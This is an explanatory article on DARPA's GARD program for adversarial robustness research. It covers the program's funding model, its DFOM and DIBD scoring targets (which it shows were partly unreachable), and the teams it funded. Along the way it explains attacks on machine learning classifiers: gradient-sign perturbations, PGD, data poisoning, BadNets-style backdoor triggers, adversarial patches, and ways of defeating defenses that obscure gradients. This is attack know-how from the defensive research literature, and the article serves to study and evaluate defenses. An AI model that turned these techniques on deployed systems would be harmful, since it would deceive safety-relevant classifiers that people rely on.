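# DARPA's GARD Program and Government Funding of Adversarial Robustness Research

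## Adversarial examples and how governments fund research on them

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the US Department of Defense that funds outside teams to attempt risky technical work. From 2019 to 2024, GARD paid universities and companies to defend machine learning systems against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err. A model has adversarial robustness if it stays accurate when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers had been attacking neural networks with adversarial examples since 2013, and by the time DARPA announced GARD, they had many attacks but very few defenses that worked.

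### One altered photograph

The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled correctly with 57.7% confidence. When they added faint noise, the classifier labeled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person. The noise changed each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

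The noise looks random, but it comes from a calculation. A classifier has a loss function, a number that grows as its answer gets worse. The gradient of that loss with respect to the image gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel to make the answer worse still. Goodfellow and colleagues kept only the sign of the gradient at each pixel and scaled it by a small number ε:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

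Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the loss and η the noise to add. This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step.

They argued that a little noise can do so much damage because a network has so many inputs. Suppose a linear model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of average size m. Changing every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn. Although ε is tiny, n is about 150,000 for a photograph at GoogLeNet's input size, so the shift can be large. Neural networks, they argued, behave linearly enough for the same calculation to apply. This explanation has not fully settled the question, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still list the cause of these vulnerabilities among the things the field has struggled to understand.

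### Types of attack

The panda is an example of an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model without changing the model itself. DARPA's GARD documents call this an "inference attack". In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an early case against spam filters. Researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email, and a filter that trained on it began to block real messages. Routine accuracy checks tend to reveal such broad damage, but poisoning attacks that target a few chosen inputs are much harder to detect.

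A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets (2017), added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and then assigned that class to any image with the patch.

An adversarial patch is a printed or digital pattern that an attacker optimizes against a trained model and then places in the scene, without touching the training data. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a sticker that, when placed on a table, made a classifier label the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker is plainly visible, but it works in any scene and under a range of transformations, and anyone could download the file and print a copy.

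Physical attacks like this made the subject interesting to a defense agency. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the press announcement for GARD, opened with an altered stop sign that a vision model misclassified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. That example came from a research demonstration, and the record of real attacks is more mundane. Vassilev and colleagues report a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using gradients.

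The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the attack method. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and so can compute gradients directly. Few real attackers have this access, but researchers assume it to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, which may include confidence scores or just the final label. Even with this limited access, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

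A transfer attack also needs no queries. The attacker builds a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and uses the resulting images against the real target. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. NIST's taxonomy classifies transfer as a technique for attackers with restricted knowledge. DARPA put it in a separate category, the "blind" attack, reasoning that it defeats any defense that relies solely on hiding the model.

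In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defense is in place and designs the attack to beat it.

### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their undefended network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong, and adversarial training reduced that to 17.9%. But they measured both figures with the one-step attack they had used in training, and a real attacker could use a better one.

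Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, dealt with this by writing down what a defense should achieve before choosing any particular attack. Their objective is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The pair (x, y) is an image and its correct label, and δ is the change that the attacker adds to the image. The set S contains every change the attacker may make, which in this work means changing each pixel by at most a fixed amount ε. L is the loss. The inner "max" represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change that makes the model most wrong. The symbol E takes the average of that worst-case loss over images drawn from the data distribution D. The outer "min" represents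 the defender, who chooses the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible. If the defender could get the average close to zero, no permitted change would fool the model, whatever algorithm the attacker used to find it.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient-sign step many times and pulls the image back inside the permitted set after each step. To see whether PGD was missing much worse attacks, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker relying on gradients would not do much better than PGD, which the experiment supports reasonably well but does not prove.

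On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. The network they trained to resist these attacks classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of attacked ones correctly. A network of the same design with ordinary training classified 95.2% of clean images correctly, about eight points more. They called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

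The defense was also slow to train, because each batch of images required seven attack steps before the model could be updated. Any guarantee it offers covers only the set S, which allows tiny changes to every pixel. A sticker on a table changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it falls well outside S. DARPA raised both complaints when it launched GARD, and then made this defense a baseline for scoring new ones.

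### Why the field was pessimistic by 2019

Adversarial training looked good mainly when compared with other defenses. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke all ten of the detection schemes they tested, which came from papers of the previous year. Many missed attacks even when the attacker did not know a detector was there.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) did the most to explain these failures. It examined nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. All nine papers had argued that their defenses withstood white-box attackers. Seven of the defenses relied on what Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients, and new attacks beat six of them completely and the seventh in part. Four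 of the seven had 0% accuracy under attack.

Strong attacks follow the gradient, so a defense that spoils the gradient makes those attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. Some defenses passed the image through a clean-up step that has no usable gradient. Because the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the clean-up normally in the forward direction but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This crude approximation is good enough over many steps. Against defenses that transformed the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For the few defenses whose long chains of computation made the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in different variables.

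They also listed symptoms that should have made the original researchers suspicious. A one-step attack should never beat a many-step attack, and an attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who cannot. If an attacker allowed to change the image without limit still fails some of the time, the attack is broken, and its failure is not evidence that the defense works.

Both defenses that did not obfuscate gradients were forms of adversarial training. The Mądry network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, close to the figure its inventors reported. A variant kept only 15%, even against a weaker attacker.

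Athalye and colleagues examined a small, deliberately chosen sample of nine papers from one conference. They left out two defenses with mathematical proofs and one aimed only at black-box attackers, and one of the nine was a detection method that its inventors had not proposed as a full defense. The result therefore has little bearing on certified defenses, which come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer (and which have their own problems with accuracy and the amount of computing they need). It does show that peer review at a leading conference was not catching bad evaluations. One structural reason is that a single working attack breaks a defense, so a defender has to show that no attack works, but a defense paper usually reports only the attacks its authors thought to try.

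DARPA invited proposals in February 2019. Its formal call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described an arms race that attackers were winning and a field that "now appears increasingly pessimistic". It also cited theoretical work suggesting that attacks on deep networks might be unavoidable. Later work supports this pessimism. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have broken over 50 published defenses, a count that includes work after 2019. Rando and colleagues describe even the problem of small pixel changes as "largely unsolved to this day".

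### Program, grant and gift

The acknowledgments in the Mądry paper list grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a Sloan Research Fellowship and fellowships from Google. A university group had thus used ordinary research grants and private awards to develop the defense that DARPA later used as a benchmark, whereas GARD offered such groups funding on quite different terms.

In an agency program, the agency picks the problem and groups compete to work on it. A program manager sets out what the agency wants, and DARPA publishes it as a broad agency announcement (BAA). GARD's first program manager was Hava Siegelmann of DARPA's Information Innovation Office. Groups had about two months, from February 12 to April 11, 2019, to produce a technical proposal of up to 25 pages and a separate cost proposal. DARPA planned the program to run for 48 months in three phases of 12, 18 and 18 months,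 with a review at the end of each. It also reserved the right to fund a proposal in increments, leaving later phases as options. A professor therefore could not safely promise a new doctoral student four years of support, and a doctorate often takes longer than that.

Each winning group, which DARPA calls a performer, owed DARPA a financial report and a call with the program manager every month, and a technical report every quarter. Twice a year its members traveled to a review meeting of three or four days, held alternately near Washington and in San Francisco. All groups had to hand over source code and representative data, and those building defenses had to submit them to tests designed by a separate government evaluator. These obligations are normal for a company with project managers, but they noticeably reduce the amount of research a professor with four students can do.

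DARPA restricted publication less than an outsider might expect of a military funder. It expected the work to count as fundamental research, which Defense Department policy keeps free of publication restrictions as far as possible, and it listed publications among the deliverables. It could still require researchers to get permission before publishing results that were likely to reveal the performance of military systems.

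DARPA could pay a GARD team through a procurement contract, a grant, a cooperative agreement, or a more flexible arrangement called an "other transaction", and its contracting officer made the final choice. The word "grant" in a paper's acknowledgments can therefore be misleading, because the team may still have had milestones to meet.

In an investigator-led grant, such as those NSF makes, the researcher proposes the question. NSF sometimes names a theme, but outside scientists review the proposal largely on its scientific merit. Awards commonly run for three to five years. The group submits annual reports and a final one, but no evaluator runs its code. If its first idea fails in the first year, the group can usually try another, though it needs NSF's approval to change the project's basic aims. Researchers may write several proposals for each one that succeeds, and they have to compete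 again when the money runs out. These grants end at different times for different groups, whereas an agency program ends for all its teams at about the same time.

Philanthropic money varies more, because each foundation or donor sets its own terms. Some foundations make project grants with a budget, a schedule and written reports, as government agencies do. Others give a university an unrestricted gift to support a named researcher and ask for little in return. Applications tend to be shorter and decisions faster. Foundations also commonly pay less than federal agencies toward overhead, the share of an award that a university takes for buildings and administration, so the university may have to cover the difference. A group that depends on a single donor needs to keep its work close to that donor's interests, and it may have no panel to appeal to if those interests change.

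## What GARD asked for and how it scored defenses

DARPA announced GARD on February 12, 2019, with three objectives. The first was a theory of what makes a machine learning system easy or hard to deceive. The second was general defense algorithms based on sound principles. The third was a way to test defenses in realistic scenarios, so that a user could tell which defense works best in a particular situation with the computing power available.

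DARPA required teams to address whole classes of threat, including attacks already in the literature and any that researchers published during the program's four years. It would not fund small improvements on current practice or defenses aimed at a single known attack. In DARPA's press announcement, Siegelmann compared the goal to the immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better the next time. In the formal call, DARPA encouraged teams to borrow from biology but cautioned that resemblance to a living system is not evidence of robustness.

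### Builders and testers

DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. Technical Area 1 (TA1) covered defenses, with a theoretical part (TA1.1) and a practical part (TA1.2). Technical Area 2 (TA2) covered the testbed, the software on which everyone's defenses would run. DARPA expected to make several awards for TA1 and one for TA2.

The theorists in TA1.1 had to show progress in each phase on at least one of four problems: measuring how well robustness carries over to new data, finding the causes of vulnerability, analyzing which scenarios can be defended, and identifying the trade-offs of a defense. DARPA would judge them largely on their papers. TA1.2, which DARPA called "the heart of the GARD program", required working code. Those teams had to state which scenarios their algorithms could handle and where the algorithms would fail.

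An organization could submit separate proposals to both areas, but winning any part of TA1 excluded it from TA2. DARPA identified organizations by their government contractor registration code, so two laboratories under the same university's code could not be split between the areas. The rule existed because a team that builds both a defense and its test will be tempted, perhaps without noticing, to build a test that the defense passes. Athalye and colleagues broke defenses whose inventors had tested them themselves.

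The government evaluator, whom DARPA selected outside the competition, designed the scenarios and ran the tests. The TA2 team supplied the attacks and programmed the standard defenses used for comparison. Because a TA1 team chose neither the attack it faced nor the defenses it was compared with, it could not inflate its score in the most obvious ways.

### What each phase required

Each of the three phases made the task harder. Every TA1 team had to work on still images and on audio, video or both. Teams could choose to defend against evasion attacks, poisoning attacks or both.

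| | Phase 1 (12 months) | Phase 2 (18 months) | Phase 3 (18 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One at a time | Several of the same kind, such as two cameras | Different kinds together, such as audio and video |
| Still images | Ordinary color | Color with depth, or infrared | Color with depth, or infrared |
| Audio | Classify sounds; identify one of 20 speakers with the same accent | Add several sound sources, sound prediction and speech-to-text with a limited vocabulary | Combine with other sensors |
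| Video | Identify and locate objects | Add several viewpoints and prediction | Combine with other sensors |
| New threats | Published evasion or poisoning attacks | Black-box attacks, backdoors, combinations of attacks | White-box attacks, attackers with more resources |

DARPA wanted image tests on the scale of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, because it thought much of the earlier work had relied on datasets too simple to be informative. It also required at least one physical-world test in each phase.

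GARD listed text only as an optional extra for TA1.2, alongside infrared, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and an experimental kind of vision chip, so a team could spend four years on the program without working on language. This was unremarkable in 2019, but it meant GARD had little to offer on language models when funders turned to them a few years later.

DARPA planned to add white-box attacks as a further difficulty in the third phase, more than two years into the program. That order is odd, because researchers usually start with the white-box attack, which is the worst case. The testers seem to have moved faster than the plan. *Scenarios*, the public documentation for the TA2 testbed, Armory, describes a satellite-image test dated June 2020 that already called for black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks. June 2020 was the middle of Phase 1 on the planned schedule.

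### What was out of scope

GARD dealt only with deception, so DARPA left out attacks that steal data or reconstruct private information from a model, along with ordinary cybersecurity for systems that contain machine learning. It also left out robustness to random noise, because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. DARPA also excluded military systems and datasets because it conceived of GARD as basic research.

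In its notice for a meeting with prospective proposers, DARPA suggested game theory and AI strategy as possible sources of inspiration, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense*. In the February call, DARPA ruled both out as topics, but a team could still use methods from them if it could show that they helped.

DARPA would not accept a method that only detected attacks, though detection could form part of a defense, for instance by prompting a system to stop accepting input. This restriction was sensible, given how badly detectors had fared against Carlini and Wagner's attacks.

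The most consequential exclusion was new attacks. DARPA stated that GARD would "rely exclusively on published attacks" and that performers could not develop new ones to advance their research. If too few attacks had been published for a proposed line of work, the government would negotiate a change to the contract. The TA2 team could add attacks as researchers published them and adapt them to a scenario.

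Restricting testers to published attacks fit poorly with recent findings, because Athalye and colleagues had needed new techniques to break the 2018 conference defenses. A tester could reproduce those techniques but might have nothing that works on a defense with a new kind of obstacle, and GARD was paying for new kinds of defense.

How much this mattered depends on what counts as adapting a published attack. Most of Armory's evasion tests are meant to include adaptive attacks on the defenses, so the testers evidently allowed themselves to modify attacks to some extent. But DARPA did not specify in the announcement how much they could change.

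### DFOM and DIBD

DARPA based its scores on four accuracy figures, all for the same task:

- N is the accuracy of an ordinary model when nobody is attacking it.
- P is the accuracy of that model under attack with no defense.
- B is the accuracy under attack with a standard defense.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defense.

The first score is the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM):

$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}$$

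The denominator is the accuracy lost to the attack, and the numerator is how much of it the new defense restored. A defense that restores none of it scores 0, and one that restores all of it scores 1.

The second is the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD):

$$\mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

DIBD divides what the new defense restored by what the standard defense restored. A score above 1 means the new defense is better, which DARPA called "the ultimate goal of defenses". Its example of a standard defense was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. DARPA preferred DIBD for comparing results across scenarios, reasoning that some scenarios are harder to defend than others and that the standard defense would also do worse in those.

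Suppose a classifier gets 90% of clean images right (N = 90) and 10% of attacked ones (P = 10). A standard defense raises accuracy on attacked images to 40% (B = 40), and a new defense raises it to 50% (M = 50). The new defense restores half of the lost accuracy, so its DFOM is 40/80, or 0.5. Its DIBD is 40/30, or 1.33.

DARPA set these targets, with DFOM before the slash and DIBD after it:

| Input | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
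|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |
| Video | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |

The defense in the example passes Phase 1 for images, though only just on DIBD. To pass Phase 2, it would need to get more than 70% of attacked images right.

Both scores vary with the inputs a tester draws, so DARPA asked for a histogram over many random samples. The targets had to be "in the 90th percentile" of the resulting values for a given attack. This could mean that 90% of the samples must beat the target, or that the 90th percentile of the scores must reach it, which would require only the best tenth of the samples to do so.

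For example, with N still at 90 and P at 10, a defense that gets 32% of attacked images right on average has an average DFOM of 0.275, a little short of the Phase 1 target. If the tester draws batches of 100 images, M will by chance be about 38 or higher in the best tenth of batches, for a DFOM of about 0.35 or higher. In the worst tenth, M will be about 26 or lower, for a DFOM of about 0.2 or lower. This defense fails on the first reading and passes on the second. The first is the more sensible standard for a security program, but the second is closer to the literal wording.

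DARPA planned to weigh the targets against other measures rather than treat them as strict pass marks. These measures included the number of queries or poisoned samples an attack needed, the kinds of error a defense made, and the computing time and energy the defense used. A defense could therefore beat its target but still need too much computing time or energy to be practical.

Neither score measures how much a defense lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. The formulas use the clean accuracy of the undefended model (N) but not that of the defended model. Yet making the Mądry network robust lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points. To fill this gap, the testbed's developers recorded clean accuracy with and without the defense. In one test of object detection in satellite images, the standard defense lowered the clean detection score from 0.284 to 0.232.

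### Targets out of reach

In the worked example, DIBD cannot exceed 3 because M, the percentage of images classified correctly, cannot exceed 100.

The problem is a general one. At best, a defense undoes the attack completely and brings M back up to N. Putting N in place of M gives the highest DIBD that any such defense can reach:

$$\mathrm{DIBD}_{\max} = \frac{N-P}{B-P}$$

In the example, the standard defense restores 30 of the 80 points of lost accuracy, or 37.5%, so the cap on DIBD is 80/30, or 2.67, and the Phase 3 image target of 3 is out of reach. In general, the cap is one divided by the share of lost accuracy that the standard defense restores. A DIBD of 3 is possible only where that share is less than a third. A DIBD of 10 requires a share of less than a tenth, and a DIBD of 100 requires less than 1%.

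A team could make M exceed N by replacing the underlying model with a better one, which the testbed's rules allowed, but this does not help much. In the example, even a flawless classifier would score 90/30, which is exactly 3, and the target was more than 3.

The same problem arises with the defense that DARPA itself named. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 95.2%, and their defended network classified 45.8% of attacked images correctly. If the attack reduces the undefended network's accuracy to roughly zero, the cap is 95.2/45.8, or about 2.1. Reaching even the Phase 2 target of 2 would then take about 92% accuracy on attacked images. A team that did this would have nearly solved the problem of small pixel changes on CIFAR-10 with one phase of the program left. GARD planned to use larger datasets, where the standard defense might restore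 less accuracy and so leave more room for improvement, but the targets were the same for every dataset.

The figures for sound and video look even stranger. A charitable explanation is that DARPA expected the standard defenses there to fail almost entirely. It noted that most work on video applied image methods frame by frame, and that the literature contained no physical audio attacks or defenses. If B is barely above P, DIBD has a tiny denominator, so it can be enormous but is also very unstable.

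Results that the developers of Armory published for their standard defenses support this. They include N, P and B for a range of tests, and the last column below shows the cap calculated from these values.

| Test and attack | N | P | B | Highest DIBD if M ≤ N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite scenes, one noise pattern for all images | 93 | 6 | 40 | 2.6 |
| Satellite scenes, patch | 93 | 23 | 21 | No meaningful value |
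| Video, small pixel changes (limit 0.004) | 92 | 0 | 81 | 1.1 |
| Video, larger pixel changes (limit 0.015) | 92 | 0 | 23 | 4.0 |
| Video, altered border, size ratio 0.10 | 92 | 0 | 3 | 31 |
| Video, altered border, size ratio 0.15 | 92 | 0 | 1 | 92 |
| Video, altered border, size ratio 0.20 | 92 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Radar and optical images, patch | 58 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The highest possible score ranges from 1.1 to 92, depending on the attack. Where it is 1.1, no defense could have met even the Phase 1 target of 1.3. The formula divides by zero at the other extreme, because the standard defense restored nothing.

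The problem is worse in the second row, because the standard defense slightly lowered accuracy, which makes the denominator negative. A new defense that raised accuracy from 23% to 80% would be a large improvement, but its DIBD would be −28.5.

These video results came from runs of 100 clips, so a B of 1 means that the standard defense got one clip right. If it had got two right, the cap would have fallen from 92 to 46. DIBD cannot exceed 100 on a test of 100 clips, because the standard defense either rescues at least one clip, which limits the ratio to 100, or rescues none, which leaves the ratio undefined. A larger test would allow a higher score, but the result would still depend on a handful of clips.

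Testers usually score speech recognition differently, by word error rate, which rises as performance gets worse and can exceed 100%. The standard defense was MP3 compression. One attack raised the error rate from 10% to 46% without compression, and the rate under that attack was 53% with it. Compression did not lower the error rate for any of the untargeted attacks for which the developers reported results with and without it.

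The choice of standard defense matters as much as the formula. DARPA had named adversarial training as its example, but a later version of Armory's *Scenarios* lists JPEG, MP3 or video compression as the standard defense for most evasion tests. Compression discards fine detail and may remove the adversarial noise too. It takes little computation and works on almost any model, so it suits a testbed that covers many tasks. But it is much easier to beat than adversarial training, so a new defense could beat it comfortably and still be poor. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, which covers patches that make an object detector report something that is not there, the stronger of two attacks succeeded 99% of the time both with and without JPEG compression. The weaker one succeeded 56% of the time without compression and 61% with it.

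### How a weak attack flatters a defense

DARPA knew that testers could produce good scores by using weak attacks. Alongside the two main scores, it listed a simpler quantity, N − M, the accuracy still lost with the defense in place. It warned that anyone could game this figure with "a weak attack and weak defense".

DFOM fixes part of the problem, because dividing by the damage done corrects for an attack that is weak against everything. In the earlier example, the attack cut accuracy from 90% to 10% and the new defense brought it back to 50%. If the tester instead uses a weak attack that cuts accuracy only to 70%, and the defense brings it back to 80%, the missing accuracy shrinks from 40 points to 10, but the DFOM is 10/20, still 0.5.

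The DFOM does not correct for an attack that works well against an undefended model but poorly against the defense. Suppose that P is still 10, but the new defense disrupts the gradient and the attack mostly fails. M is then 80, and the DFOM is 0.875. A better attacker gets around the disruption and lowers M to 20, which gives a DFOM of 0.125. The tester could not have detected the problem from N or P, since both are the same in the two cases. Athalye and colleagues had found this mistake in most of the defenses they examined.

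The same thing can happen to DIBD, perhaps more easily. By 2019 researchers had spent two years attacking adversarial training, so B was likely to be accurate. A new defense had not had that scrutiny. With B at 40, the weaker attack gives a DIBD of 70/30, or 2.33, which passes Phase 2. The better attack gives 10/30, or 0.33, and the new defense turns out to be far worse than adversarial training.

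The strength of the attack can also change whether a defense meets the target, even without a trick of this kind. In the video results above, the attacks with limits of 0.004 and 0.015 both reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero, so they are equally strong by that measure. But video compression restored accuracy to 81% against the smaller changes and only 23% against the larger ones. If compression were scored as a new defense, its DFOM would be 0.88 in the first case, well above the Phase 2 target, and 0.25 in the second, below the Phase 1 target.

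A fair DIBD also requires that M and B come from equally well-informed attackers. The B of 40% for satellite scenes came from images that the testers had optimized against the undefended model and then passed through JPEG compression, so the attacker did not know about the compression. If the testers then used an adaptive attack on a new defense and divided by that B, they would hold the new defense to a stricter standard than the old one.

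In a later object-detection test, the developers of Armory reported no result with the defense in place for one attack on color images, because the attack needed a gradient and their JPEG code was not fully differentiable. Athalye and colleagues had published a workaround for this problem in 2018.

Separating TA1 from TA2 offered some protection here, since the builders of a defense could not pick an attack that suited it. But an independent tester with two weeks and a library of published attacks may do less damage to a defense than a hostile expert with two months, and the score will not show which of them tested it.

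### Whether anyone met the targets

There seems to be no published DFOM or DIBD score for any GARD defense, and no public notice that DARPA changed the targets. The testing certainly took place, since Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* includes a version of the software issued "for Eval 7", which roughly fits DARPA's plan for two evaluations a year. The scores may well be in the teams' quarterly reports to DARPA.

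DARPA's public statements are more general. Its program page, *GARD*, describes the program's goals and the tools it produced but gives no results. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that Matt Turek, deputy director of the office that ran GARD, said in March 2024 that the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks. This may be true, but it does not show whether GARD met its targets, because a defense can be the best available and still restore far less than 95% of the lost accuracy.

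The testers seem to have come to rely on other measures. For later tests, Armory lists the share of objects a detector misses, the number of nonexistent objects it reports per image, and a composite score for tracking several pedestrians through a video. For poisoning, the main figures include how often the backdoor works and whether a filter meant to remove poisoned data also removes legitimate but unusual examples. These measures are more informative than a single accuracy figure, and they do not fit neatly into N, P, B and M. The documentation also mentions "derivative metrics" for many tests, so the testers may have kept calculating something like DFOM and DIBD as well.

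The closest thing to an insider's verdict on GARD is an interview that Bruce Draper gave for the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6* in the year before the program ended. Draper had taken over from Siegelmann as program manager shortly before the work began. He thought that the practice of defending and evaluating models was improving but that theory lagged behind. Cryptographers can say how much security a longer key adds, he pointed out, but his field had no equivalent. He did not expect anyone to find "one defense that will be perfect forever", and hoped instead for a community that would keep producing new defenses as new attacks appeared. That goal is reasonable, and considerably more modest than a DFOM above 0.95 against every attack in the literature.

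## Who received GARD money, and how much

Draper was less sure how many organizations GARD was paying. "I think we have 15 partners," he told the Open Source Initiative, and said universities were doing most of the work. DARPA does not seem to have published a full list. A few announcements from the Pentagon and the recipients identify eight organizations, and one announcement gives the exact size of an award.

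### The teams and their roles

A DARPA project summary that the Pentagon's test office posted in May 2022 jointly credits five of the eight with GARD's public software, data and training material. The other three announced their own awards.

| Organization | Role in GARD | Published award |
|---|---|---|
| Two Six Technologies, a US defense research company | Testing; the Armory testbed | None found |
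| IBM | Testing; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defenses | None found |
| MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government | Testing; datasets | None found |
| University of Chicago | Shares credit for the public tools | None found |
| Google Research | Tutorials on evaluating defenses | None found |
| Intel, with the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) | Defenses for object detection | "Multimillion-dollar", four years |
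| University of Maryland | Defenses, proofs and theory | $3.1 million, four years |

University teams developed most of GARD's defense algorithms. Draper explained that companies such as IBM, MITRE and Two Six did most of the testing work because testing is "often more of a corporate function". The Pentagon's summary makes the program look mostly corporate because it covers the shared tools, and only one of the five organizations it lists is a university. If about 15 partners is right, roughly seven are missing from the table, and most of those are probably universities that built defenses or worked on theory.

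Draper was talking about the work, though, and the money may have been divided differently. A company's engineers cost much more than doctoral students, so universities could have done most of the research on less than half the budget.

DARPA barred any organization that won money to build defenses from also working on the testbed. IBM seems to have been on the testing side throughout, even though ART contains defenses. Draper's account suggests that the university teams wrote most of the algorithms that DARPA distributed through ART, while IBM supplied the library that held them. Some of IBM's developers were in Ireland, and Draper said that foreign universities "can and do apply" for DARPA money, although he did not name any that had won a GARD award.

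MITRE may not have competed for its place. DARPA chose GARD's government evaluator outside the competition, and such jobs usually go to nonprofits that, like MITRE, run government research centers. Draper's description of MITRE's work fits this role, but he did not call MITRE the evaluator.

It is also unclear whether Google received any money. Draper counted Google among the partners. But according to DefenseScoop, DARPA's Matt Turek said in March 2024 that the agency had created some algorithms with "the research teams that we're funding" and also with researchers at Google, which suggests that Google was not one of the funded teams. Google may have contributed only its researchers' time, in which case DARPA paid slightly fewer organizations than there were partners.

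### The Maryland and Intel awards

The only exact figure is $3.1 million over four years, reported by the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS) in *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. Tom Goldstein, an associate professor of computer science, led the work. His partners were John Dickerson, Furong Huang, Abhinav Shrivastava and David Jacobs, all in Maryland's computer science department, and Jonathan Katz of George Mason University, who also had an appointment at UMIACS.

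The team aimed to improve defenses against evasion and poisoning attacks, find defenses mathematically proven to work against certain attacks, and develop a theory of why systems are vulnerable. These goals covered both the theoretical and practical halves of GARD's defense work.

Goldstein's team also planned to study systems such as copyright detectors and stock market bots, which had little to do with the images, sound and video in DARPA's test plan. As far as Goldstein knew, nobody had examined the security of machine learning in those applications. A GARD team could therefore pursue some of its own questions, as long as it also did what DARPA had asked for.

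The award works out to $775,000 a year. Divided equally among the six professors, that would be about $129,000 each, including the university's overhead. At typical American costs, this pays for one doctoral student and perhaps a month or two of the professor's summer salary. Maryland may well have divided the money less evenly, but either way the award would have covered only part of what six professors needed to run their groups.

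Intel announced its award in April 2020, about twelve months after proposals were due (Intel, 2020). Jason Martin, a principal engineer at Intel Labs, led the company's part. In the first phase, Intel and Georgia Tech worked on object detection in still images and video, using what they called spatial, temporal and semantic coherence. Real scenes are consistent in ways that a deceived detector's output may not be. For instance, a car does not normally disappear for one frame of a video and come back in the next, so such a disappearance is a reason to suspect an attack.

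As the prime contractor, Intel held the agreement with DARPA, and Georgia Tech worked under Intel. This common arrangement makes university funding hard to trace. A search of federal awards by recipient would turn up the prime contractor, while the university's share would appear, if at all, in separate subcontract records. Acknowledgments in research papers can fill some of the gaps, but they rarely give amounts.

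Technology companies were already spending heavily on AI, but Draper said government funding was needed because Silicon Valley had done so little on defenses. He thought one reason was that most commercial AI in use at the time was not safety-critical. A bad movie recommendation is an inconvenience, but he was worried about an attack on self-driving cars. This is a reasonable case for public money, although it applies less well to Intel, which said in its announcement that it had "a significant stake in the outcome".

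### Program managers

Draper, a computer science professor at Colorado State University, took over from Hava Siegelmann before the research began, so he had to run a program whose ambitious targets Siegelmann had announced. Such changes are routine at DARPA, which hires program managers for limited terms, usually of a few years. Federal News Network introduced Draper as GARD's program manager in a radio interview, and DARPA's 2022 summary lists him as project lead.

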